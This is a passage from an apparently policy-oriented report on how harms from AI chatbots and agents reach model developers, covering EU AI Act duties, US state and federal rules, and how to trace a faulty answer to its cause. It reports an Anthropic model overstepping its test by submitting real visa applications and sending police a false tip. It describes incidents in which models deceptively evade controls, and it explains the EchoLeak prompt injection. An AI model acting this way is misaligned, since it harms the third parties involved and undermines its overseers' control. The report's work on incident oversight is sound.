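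A safe harbour from the model developer would probably not cover the deployer's part of the system. If a researcher sent the pharmacy's chatbot 10,000 automated questions, the pharmacy could still object under its own terms. The developer's abuse monitoring might also flag the questions, and the researcher might need some time to convince the developer that they were harmless. PIRG avoided most of these difficulties by buying a toy as an ordinary customer and talking to it, but it could observe only the toy's spoken responses.

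The central body, which the proposal calls a Disclosure Coordination Center, would receive each report and send it to everyone who might need it, which could include model developers, hosts, application developers and government agencies. In Kumma's case, the centre could have sent the sexual conversations to OpenAI, the match-lighting instructions to Mistral and both to FoloToy. It could also have warned other toymakers. The public would see the report after the companies had had time to fix the problems.

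Distributing reports widely is risky because, if a flaw works on ten models and only two developers have repaired it, a leaked report would show attackers how to exploit the other eight. The centre would therefore decide how long sensitive flaws stay secret and consider requests to extend that period. It would also struggle to find every affected company, because deployers often don't disclose which model they use. Developers and hosts have the most complete customer lists, so the centre would need them to forward warnings to their customers. The centre as described could not force companies that received a report to repair the flaw.

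### How many small complaints become evidence

A flaw report suits a researcher who can repeat a test. The daughter in the pharmacy case can't do that, and has only one bad experience to describe. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to use accounts like hers, in which people report their own experiences with a particular system, an organisation combines the reports over time, and some patterns in the combined reports lead to action. Dai and colleagues knew of no public mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

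The main model for Dai and colleagues is the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination. Its staff look for events reported unusually often after a given vaccine, and a single report rarely proves anything. After the first Covid-19 vaccinations, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated among younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that separating the reports by age and sex from the start could have revealed this sooner.

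They contrast this with the complaint database of the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. That helps the individual customer, but Dai and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or legislation that had come from the complaints as a whole, even though academics have found worrying patterns in them. A model developer could similarly reply to 25 people who report injuries without anyone comparing the reports.

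A rise in complaints might reveal a pattern. Suppose an organisation receives an average of four complaints a week about missing safety warnings in applications that use a particular model, then receives twelve in one week. If complaints arrive independently, the Poisson formula puts the chance of twelve or more in a normal week at about 1 in 1,100, so the organisation has good reason to investigate.

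Repeated checking weakens that evidence. Over a year of weekly checks, the chance of at least one false alarm of this size is about 5 per cent. If the organisation tracked 500 equally common kinds of complaint, it could expect a false alarm roughly every two weeks. To avoid this problem, an earlier method by some of the same researchers uses a sequential test, which lets an analyst check again whenever a new report comes in. The threshold for evidence at each check is set high enough to keep the total risk of a false alarm below a chosen limit.

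No test can fully correct for people's decisions about whether to report. The number of reports depends on three things:

expected reports = sessions × rate of harm × share of harms that people report.

If newspaper coverage of an AI toy makes parents three times as likely to complain, reports could rise from four to twelve without any change in the toy. Differences in willingness to complain can also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose older customers file three times as many reports per session as younger ones. If the analyst can safely assume that no group is more than twice as likely as another to report a harm, older customers must experience at least 1.5 times as many harms per session. Without such an assumption, the difference could come entirely from their willingness to complain.

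Some users rarely report harms. A five-year-old won't fill in a form about what an AI teddy bear said, and a parent in the next room may not have heard it. Social media also gives a distorted sample. Complaints there helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw an overly flattering version of ChatGPT in 2025, but a fault that affects a few patients on blood thinners is much less likely to go viral.

Other reports will be false or impossible to check. Campaigners or competitors might flood a company with complaints, as people do with bad reviews. A transcript makes a claim easier to check, but it may contain private details, and users of a talking toy may not have one. An organisation could investigate a random sample of reports to estimate how many are genuine overall. If it checked 50 of 1,000 reports and confirmed 30, it could estimate that about 600 were genuine, though the true figure could plausibly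 be between about 460 and 730.

Who collects the reports also matters. A model developer knows when it updated the model and can repair it, but it can also ignore or hide an embarrassing pattern in the reports. A deployer can collect reports about its own application, as one hospital system did with an AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments. Comments from its clinicians suggested that the tool tended to make mistakes with medicines that patients take on a schedule. The hospital system could warn its staff and tell the tool's maker, but if another company developed the underlying model, that company would depend on the maker to pass the information on.

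An independent organisation can combine reports from many deployers and put public pressure on a developer that does nothing. But it cannot see the traffic, so it would have to get session counts from the hosts. It also needs steady funding. Dai and colleagues mention UberCheats, a once-praised browser extension for auditing Uber that no longer exists.

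## What the law requires to be reported, and to whom

Reporting harms is voluntary for users and consumer groups, but the EU's AI Act and state laws in California and New York require some companies to report certain incidents to a public authority. In October 2026, the US federal government also began asking for reports. None of these rules requires a business that built an application to report incidents to the company that trained the model.

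The Act and the industry use "deployer" differently, so this section avoids the term. Here, "system provider" means the business that builds the application, and "using organisation" means an organisation that uses a finished system, such as a hospital with a triage tool.

### Incidents in high-risk systems

The Act requires system providers to report incidents only if their system is high-risk. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit, or because it is part of a product with its own EU safety rules, such as a medical device.

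The incident must also be serious, which means it must involve a death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The system may have led to the harm directly or indirectly, but near misses don't count.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply this definition. A condition that puts someone in hospital counts as serious harm to health, so the father's bleed in the pharmacy case would qualify even though he survived. Indirect harm includes cases where a system misreads a scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The draft excludes harm caused by users' own unexpected errors, and a company could argue that this exception covers a customer who never read the leaflet in the packet.

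Reporting normally starts with the using organisation. Under Article 26(5), as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, the process works as follows:

1. The using organisation monitors the system. If it identifies a serious incident, it immediately informs the system provider, then the importer or distributor and the national market surveillance authority. The draft guidance interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the using organisation takes over the provider's reporting duties.
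2. The system provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Article 73, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces in full, requires this as soon as the provider has established that a link between its system and the harm is at least reasonably likely. The latest date is usually 15 days after the provider or the using organisation became aware of the incident. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later.
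3. The system provider investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action.
4. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days. National authorities also notify the Commission of every serious incident, whether or not they acted on it.

At the third step, the provider must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance lists software updates and configuration changes as possible examples. If these rules applied to the pharmacy, it might have to tell the authority before rewriting its chatbot's system prompt. But a model developer that hadn't heard about the incident could remove some of the evidence by replacing the model, without breaking this rule.

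Article 72 requires system providers to actively collect and analyse data on how their system performs throughout its lifetime, from organisations that use it or from other sources. Those organisations must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control them, unless other law provides otherwise. OpenAI and Anthropic normally keep API traffic for only 30 days, so these logs might still contain a record of the conversation if someone complains two months after an injury.

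If other EU laws already require a company to report incidents under equivalent rules, the AI Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. Under the draft guidance's interpretation, these companies include banks and energy suppliers. The draft's example of such a breach is software that rations electricity and systematically cuts off low-income areas. If the same software caused an ordinary blackout, the company would report it under a different law, often to a different authority.

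### Incidents involving the most capable models

Model developers have a separate duty under Article 55, but only for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

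Article 55 doesn't specify how a developer should find out about incidents in other companies' products, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives some guidance. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow it has to show the Commission that it complies with the article in some other way.

Measure 3.5 of the Code commits signatories to monitoring their models after release. Suggested methods include collecting feedback from end users, offering anonymous reporting channels and incident forms, talking regularly with affected groups, watching public forums, and recording breaches of the model's use restrictions. Signatories must consider these methods, but none is compulsory. However, if a signatory offers an application built on its own model, its monitoring must cover the model inside that application.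 The measure has no equivalent sentence about applications that other companies build. For a company like OpenAI, this requirement would cover ChatGPT but not a teddy bear that a toymaker builds using an OpenAI model.

The same measure contains a limited version of the safe harbour that Longpre and Appel want for researchers. Signatories give some independent evaluators free access to their models and promise not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing if they follow certain rules. Signatories also can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, and the promise doesn't clearly cover a consumer group that buys a toy in a shop and tests it.

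Under Measure 9.1, which deals specifically with incidents, signatories review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. A developer that did this properly would have found PIRG's report on the FoloToy bear without waiting for PIRG to get in touch. Signatories also make it easier for downstream companies, users and others to report incidents by telling them about direct reporting channels "if available". That qualifier weakens the commitment considerably, because a developer without a direct channel could argue that it had nothing to tell them about. The Code binds only the developer, so a pharmacy chain that is told about a reporting form has no duty under the Code to use it.

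Under Measure 9.2, the developer's report to the AI Office must state, to the best of the developer's knowledge, the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model's involvement, and what the developer has done or plans to do. Later versions of the report add an analysis of the root cause, with the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, and any related patterns found through monitoring, including near misses.

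In the pharmacy case, a developer that hosted the model could supply the inputs and outputs if it still had the conversation. The medical details and the behaviour of the pharmacy's filter would have to come from someone else. The Code allows such gaps if the report mentions them. It also acknowledges that relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a developer learns of an incident.

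After the first report, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. It keeps the documentation it has gathered about incidents for at least five years. This requirement doesn't cover ordinary traffic, so the developer may already have deleted the relevant conversation by the time someone complains.

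It is less certain that every individual injury belongs in these reports. The Code sets a deadline for "a death of a person", so on a plain reading a single death is enough. But the Code is also meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of controlling systemic risks, and a developer might argue that one bad answer about painkillers isn't such a risk. The Act is little help because, according to the draft guidance, it defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, not models. The Commission explains how it applies the term to general-purpose models in its guidelines on those models.

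### Whether anyone has to tell the model developer

System providers report to national authorities, and the developers of the most capable models report to the AI Office. A model developer would learn of an incident through the law only if the system provider or an authority had a duty to report it to the developer. The table covers the articles that might impose such a duty.

| Article | Who gives information to whom | Would the model developer hear of an incident? |
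|---|---|---|
| 25(4) | The model's supplier to the system provider, under a written agreement | Only if the agreement says so, or the provider asks for help |
| 26(5) | The using organisation to the system provider, importer or distributor, and authority | No |
| 53(1)(b) | The model developer to system providers (documentation) | No |
| 55(1)(c) | The model developer to the AI Office | No, it must already know |
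| 72 | Using organisations and other sources to the system provider | No |
| 73 | The system provider to the national authority, which notifies the Commission | No |
| 75(3) | The AI Office to a national authority that lacks information about the model | Possibly, if the AI Office questions the developer |

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring providers to tell model suppliers about harms. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free and open-source suppliers are generally exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. Because the provider must investigate serious incidents, the agreement ought to cover help with investigations, and the provider would almost certainly have to describe what happened when asking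 for that help.

Still, the article covers what the provider needs from the supplier. A provider that thinks it can manage alone, or would rather not discuss its mistakes, can investigate without contacting the developer. The two companies could add a clause to their agreement on reporting incidents to the developer, but the article doesn't require one. It does allow the AI Office to publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, which could include such a clause.

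Under Article 75(3), a national authority can ask the AI Office for help if it can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the underlying model. The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. It may have to get this information from the developer, who would then learn that an authority was investigating something. But the authority must first have made "all appropriate efforts" to obtain the information itself, so this is likely to happen late and only in difficult cases.

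The problem doesn't arise when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the high-risk system built on it, because the system provider and the model developer are then effectively the same. With some exceptions, that company sends its incident reports to the AI Office.

It makes sense for the Act to send reports to authorities, because they can order a recall, which a model developer can't, and have no commercial interest in the outcome. The draft guidance says the reporting duty should help authorities spot harmful patterns early, hold providers to account, allow timely corrective measures and build public trust. It doesn't mention helping suppliers improve their components. In principle the Commission could do the pooling described in the first section, since it receives notice of every serious incident in a high-risk system and its AI Office receives the model developers'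 reports. It could then notice, for example, that incidents in twenty applications involved the same model. But the reports would have to name the model, and someone at the Commission would have to compare them and contact the developer, none of which Articles 55 and 73 require.

### When the deadlines start to run

The deadlines for system providers and model developers look almost identical, but they start at different moments.

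| Harm | System provider (Article 73) | Model developer (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days |
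| The deadline runs from | The day the provider or using organisation becomes aware of the incident | The day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved |

(System providers also have only two days for a "widespread infringement", a serious incident that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries.)

Under the Code of Practice, a developer has ten days to report a death, starting when it learns that its model was involved. It must report even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the death. A developer may read in the newspaper that a man died after a pharmacy's chatbot gave him dangerous advice. If the article doesn't name the model, and the pharmacy uses the model through a reseller, the ten days have not begun.

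A developer that pays little attention will therefore have fewer deadlines to meet than one that investigates every rumour. The commitments to monitor the model and review media reports are meant to prevent this, but they are vague, while the deadlines are exact. It would be much easier for an official to show that a developer reported on day 14 instead of day 10 than to show that it should have discovered the incident earlier.

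It would be difficult to start the deadline earlier, however. If it ran from the date of death, it would often expire before anyone had connected the death with a chatbot. Requiring system providers to notify the developer would address the problem more directly, because the developer's ten days could then start when the notice arrived.

### What applies in December 2026

Most of the rules for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

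| Rules | Date of application |
|---|---|
| Model developers' duties, including Article 55 | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Articles 72 and 73 | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Articles 25 and 26 and the high-risk classification, for uses in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| The same rules for systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus neither amended nor postponed Article 73, so the article, read alone, has applied since August. But it binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. This most likely means that nobody has to report under Article 73 until those rules apply, though this isn't explicit in the Omnibus. The law firm Pinsent Masons also counted incident reporting among the delayed high-risk rules when the EU institutions reached their provisional deal.

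Many systems will be exempt for longer. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply will have to follow them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 and never significantly changed could therefore stay outside the reporting rules indefinitely. Few applications stay unchanged for long, and replacing an application's foundation model might count as a significant change, but the recital that explains the exemption doesn't cover that case.

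The Commission also doesn't appear to have issued final guidance on Article 73, which the Act required by 2 August 2025. It published a draft on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). The draft has gaps where examples should go, and part of it is out of date. It lists machinery among the products that Article 73 covers, but the Omnibus has moved machinery under its own sector's rules, to which the Commission must add matching requirements by August 2028.

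The AI Office is in a stronger position with model developers because Article 55 already applies, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for certain AI systems, including most of those built by the developer of the underlying model, and these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. Providers of these systems will send it their incident reports if the systems are high-risk, but the high-risk delay applies to them too. For now, the incident reports that the Act requires should come to the AI Office from developers of models with systemic risk. There seem to be no public figures on how many reports it has received or how many concerned another company's application.

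### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers of "frontier models", the models that took the most computing power to train, to report "critical safety incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list the four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
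- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The developer has 15 days to report an incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

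This law goes further than the EU's in one respect, because the fourth kind of incident requires no actual harm. But it covers a much narrower range of harms. The statute limits "catastrophic risk" to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Ordinary bad advice from a chatbot fits none of the four kinds of incident, even if someone dies as a result. The law also requires reports only from the model's developer, not from businesses that build applications on the model.

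New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition of a reportable incident. An earlier version tied reporting to much larger disasters, those causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she announced that developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it had occurred. The act was due to take effect at the start of 2027.

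### Federal requests for incident reports

The federal steps followed an embarrassing disclosure. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), an opinion piece for Tech Policy Press, describes how Anthropic was testing whether a model could fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government in October.

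The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. Days later it asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had objected to Anthropic's questions about military use of Claude, to design a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. The task force's demand doesn't have the force of a statute, and Hoefer mentions no penalty for developers that fail to disclose incidents.

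A day later, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and evaluation of advanced AI agents. The practices centre on the "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. An attack by an outsider, such as a hidden instruction on a web page, doesn't count as the primary cause. The agencies also define a near miss as an event that creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident, and set up channels through which companies can report both to them. They advise companies to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and find the root cause before restarting the system.

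A control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. In the pharmacy case, by contrast, a man was badly hurt although the model did nothing its operator had forbidden. The practices will help a developer learn from its own tests, but they weren't written for harms in its customers' products.

Another episode from Anthropic's disclosure shows that a rule requiring immediate reporting can achieve little on its own. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip. Anthropic detected this in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The rule could have removed only the days between detection and notice. Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip, even though the model sent it during Anthropic's own testing, where the company controlled the model and could read everything it did.

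### A death linked to the pharmacy chatbot

Suppose the father in the pharmacy case dies of the bleed. The pharmacy chain built the chatbot and runs it on its website, so under EU law the chain is both the system provider and the using organisation.

If he dies in December 2026, the chain has no duty to report the death under the AI Act, because the high-risk rules don't apply yet. The doctors who treated him have no such duty either, because they neither built nor used the chatbot. The model developer is the only company that might have to report it. If its model has systemic risk and it finds out the model was involved, it has ten days under the Code to tell the AI Office. It could hear of the death from the daughter, a journalist or the pharmacy, but none of them has to contact it.

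Even once the high-risk rules apply, the chain will have to report anything only if the law classifies the chatbot as high-risk. Annex III includes systems for the emergency triage of patients, but a chatbot that gives a shop's general advice on painkillers probably doesn't belong there.

The chatbot could instead be a medical device, if its purpose is to advise individual patients on treatment. Some medical devices that contain AI are high-risk under the AI Act, but for those devices Article 73(10) limits reports under the Act to breaches of fundamental rights. Any duty to report the death would have to come from medical-device law, and the report would go to a medical-device authority.

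The AI Act's own process would apply in full only if the chatbot counted as high-risk under Annex III. Imagine that it does, that the chain launched it in January 2028, and that the father dies on the last day of that month:

- **1 March.** The daughter works out what happened and complains to the pharmacy, which now knows of the death.
- **11 March.** The pharmacy's ten days end. It reports to the national authority, which notifies the Commission and has until 18 March to take appropriate measures.
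- **5 June.** A newspaper names the model. The developer reads the article and realises that its model was involved.
- **15 June.** The developer's ten days end, and it reports to the AI Office.

Everyone in this example meets every deadline, yet the developer learns of the death more than four months after it happened and almost three months after the pharmacy's report. If the newspaper hadn't named the model, the developer might never have found out.

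| Rules | Who must report the death | To whom and by when | Where the information stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules, December 2026 | Nobody | n/a | At the pharmacy |
| EU high-risk rules from December 2027, if Annex III covers the chatbot | The pharmacy | National authority, within 10 days of learning of the death | At the Commission, unless an official contacts the developer |
| The same, if the chatbot is a medical device | The pharmacy, if medical-device law requires it | The medical-device authority, under that law's deadlines | At that authority |
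| EU rules for models with systemic risk, already in force | The model developer | AI Office, within 10 days of learning that its model was involved | At the pharmacy, if nobody tells the developer |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | n/a | At the pharmacy |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | n/a | At the pharmacy |
| White House task force's demand | Possibly the model developer | Federal officials, immediately | At the pharmacy, if nobody tells the developer |
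| Federal voluntary practices | Nobody | n/a | At the pharmacy |

The entry for the White House demand is uncertain because "incidents involving their models", read literally, could include a death caused by an answer from a customer's chatbot. The examples in Hoefer's account are breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which suggests that the task force did not have such deaths in mind.

In the EU, the daughter could also complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone do this if they have grounds to think that a company has broken the Act. She wouldn't need to know whose model it was, but she would have to point to a rule that the pharmacy might have broken, and leaving out a warning about ibuprofen doesn't obviously break one.

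## Tracing a harm to the model and correcting it

A newspaper story about a death linked to a pharmacy's chatbot may start the model developer's ten-day reporting deadline, but the story would probably leave out the chatbot's instructions, the documents it drew on and the full text of its answer. Without those, the developer's engineers can't tell whether the model was at fault.

### What a usable report contains

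*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records an investigator needs. The paper covers agents, but most of the list also applies to a simple chatbot. The table adapts the list to the pharmacy and adds the details of harm that Sidhu and colleagues request in their reporting template.

| Item | What it helps to establish | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version, date and time | Which model to test | Deployer and host |
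| System prompt | Whether the pharmacy's instructions caused the error | Deployer and host |
| Conversation | What the customer asked and what the model wrote | Deployer and host |
| Retrieved documents | Whether the model had the right facts | Passages sent to the model: deployer and host. The rest of the database: deployer only |
| Tool calls and results | What an agent did and what came back | Deployer and host, but the tool's operator may know more |
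| Settings | How much the answers vary | Deployer and host |
| The filter's record | Whether the pharmacy's software changed the answer | Deployer only |
| What happened afterwards | Whether anyone came to harm, and how badly | The customer and her doctors. The deployer knows only if someone complains |

Once the host has deleted its logs, the deployer may be the only company that still has any of this information. The deployer should also send the request's ID number, which the host can use to find the exchange if its logs still exist.

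Few people could fill in every row on the day they discover a harm, so Sidhu and colleagues let reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and add to the report later. They also ask reporters to describe what the system did before suggesting why it did so. When logs contain private material such as health records, Ezell and colleagues suggest putting a redacted log in the report and keeping the full one for investigators who ask for it.

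### One wrong dose, four possible causes

In the ibuprofen case, the request contained the leaflet's warning, so nobody could blame a missing document. Suppose the same pharmacy receives a complaint that is harder to trace. The pharmacy has replaced its children's paracetamol syrup with one twice as strong, so a six-year-old now needs 5 ml instead of 10 ml. A mother says the chatbot told her to give 10 ml. She did so for two days, and her son is in hospital.

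| Possible cause | What happened | Test | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User misreading | The chatbot wrote 5 ml, but the mother misread it or remembered the old dose | Read the answer as it appeared on her screen | The pharmacy, or the mother if she kept a screenshot |
| Outdated document | The database still held the old leaflet, and the model copied it correctly | Compare the passages in the request with the current leaflet | The pharmacy. The host can see the passages but may not know that the syrup changed |
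| Faulty system prompt | The pharmacy's instructions included a sample answer that mentioned 10 ml | Remove the sample, keep everything else and ask again | Anyone with the full request and access to the same model version |
| Model error | The instructions and leaflet were correct, but the model wrote 10 ml | Send the correct request many times, then try other instructions and medicines | The pharmacy or the developer, but only the developer can also examine how it trained the model |

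The first two tests require only reading, so it makes sense to start with them. A pharmacy that wants to avoid blame may be too quick to conclude that a parent misread the chatbot's answer, and there seem to be no public figures on how often people misread correct answers. If several parents make the same mistake, the pharmacy should probably change how the chatbot words its answers.

Anthropic used the system prompt test in April 2026, while investigating complaints about its coding tool, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company had told the model to keep final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more detail. Weeks of internal testing had revealed no problem. Engineers then removed lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each on a wider set of tests, and one test showed a 3 per cent drop in quality. They withdrew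 the instruction four days after its release. The pharmacy's fifty-word limit could do similar damage, but the pharmacy would be much less likely to have tests that could reveal it.

Causes can also combine. Imagine that the pharmacy's software had sent the model both leaflets, old and new. The pharmacy now repeats the mother's question 200 times in each of four versions, with these invented results:

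| | Both leaflets | New leaflet only |
|---|---|---|
| With the fifty-word limit | 30 wrong doses | 0 |
| Without the limit | 4 wrong doses | 0 |

Without the word limit, the model usually explains that the syrup comes in two strengths and asks which bottle the mother has. With the limit, it more often answers from one leaflet without mentioning the other. The pharmacy should delete the old leaflet, but the finding is also useful to the developer, because a model that chooses between conflicting documents without saying so could cause harm in any application with a word limit. The developer won't find out if the pharmacy records the cause as "outdated document" and closes the case.

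Few developers say publicly how they would trace a harm to their model. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published safety frameworks of 11 developers and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA mentioned "downstream attribution". NVIDIA's method is a watermark, which identifies output as AI-generated but wouldn't explain why it contained, for example, a wrong dose.

### Why a developer may fail to reproduce the error

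A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities and normally picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. In the formula that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give, the probability of token i is

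e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T),

where z is a token's score and T is the temperature. Suppose the model is choosing between "5", with a score of 3, and "10", with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, it picks "10" about 12 per cent of the time. At 0.5, it does so less than 2 per cent of the time. An engineer who tests the question at the wrong temperature could therefore badly underestimate the danger.

Rare errors also take many attempts to find. If the model gives the wrong dose 2 per cent of the time, as it did without the word limit, the chance of seeing no error in ten attempts is about 82 per cent (0.98^10). The engineer would need about 150 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. The zeros in the table don't prove that the error is gone, since after 200 attempts without an error the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5 per cent.

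Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always pick the highest-scoring token, but its answers can still vary. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process several customers' requests in a batch. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding can depend on what else is in the batch, which occasionally changes the token with the highest score. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because the seed controls only the random choice of tokens. Engineers can eliminate the variation. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, got identical results in 1,000 runs of a small model, though this reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5 per cent.

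Besides the four causes above, the host's servers can cause errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three such faults that affected its API customers in August and September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong type of server, affecting about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16 per cent in the worst hour. Another could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next.

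Anthropic found the early complaints hard to distinguish from the usual mix of feedback. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback, so they often couldn't examine the failures they needed to reproduce. They never reproduced one of the faults on Sonnet 4, but reversed the suspected change there anyway as a precaution. A developer can correct a fault without proving its cause if the correction is easy enough to make.

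### When the model has changed since the harm

Even an exact copy of the mother's request is of limited use if the model that answered it is no longer available. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how nine developers disclose changes to their models. All nine gave their models versioned names, but only five documented names that customers could use to stay on one version. Only two published a list of which version each general name currently pointed to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A pharmacy that recorded only that name would also need the exact date to work out which release had answered.

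Developers can also keep a model's name while changing a system prompt, a safety classifier or the rules that route requests. The same model can behave differently on different hosts. Microsoft's Azure cloud by default adds content filters that OpenAI's own API doesn't have. Some hosts also store a model's parameters at lower numerical precision to save money. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision for each model.

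Chauvin and colleagues looked for unannounced changes to 189 model services from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, they sent each service the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected open-weight models and none affected the 19 OpenAI services. The method can't show whether a provider changed the model or only its servers, and the providers that replied to questions declined to give details.

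A deployer could run the same check on its own model to learn whether something had changed between the harm and the investigation. This would cost about 14 cents a year at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. But the check needs probabilities that only 23 per cent of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter return. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a method that works without them.

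### Incidents involving agents

An agent can make a mistake at any of dozens of steps, and the harmful step may come long after the one that caused it. Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how companies built the agent, and stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the training method, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the software that connects the model to its tools.
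- **Contextual factors** come from the particular task, such as a vague request, a tool that is temporarily unavailable or a web page with malicious instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in the agent's work. The agent may overlook information, misunderstand it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly.

The last group doesn't imply that agents think as people do. Ezell and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that adds card payments to a website. The agent might overlook existing payment code, fail to infer that subscriptions need a monthly charge, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out handling for failed payments, and each mistake suggests a different remedy.

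The main case is EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported and Microsoft fixed in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant reveal private data. All three groups of causes apply. The scaffolding didn't filter out the instructions, the inbox contained a malicious email, and the model either mistook the attacker's instructions for the user's or recognised that they weren't the user's and followed them anyway. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell which from public information.

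An investigator would need a log of all the model's inputs and outputs, and a separate log for each part of the scaffolding. The model's reasoning trace, the working notes it writes before acting, might show how it interpreted the email, although these notes don't always reflect how a model reached its decision. A record of recent changes would show whether an update had introduced the weakness. For other incidents, the investigator would also need to know the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping basket. Users may hold some of the evidence, including the permissions they gave the agent.

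### Corrections and their cost to other deployers

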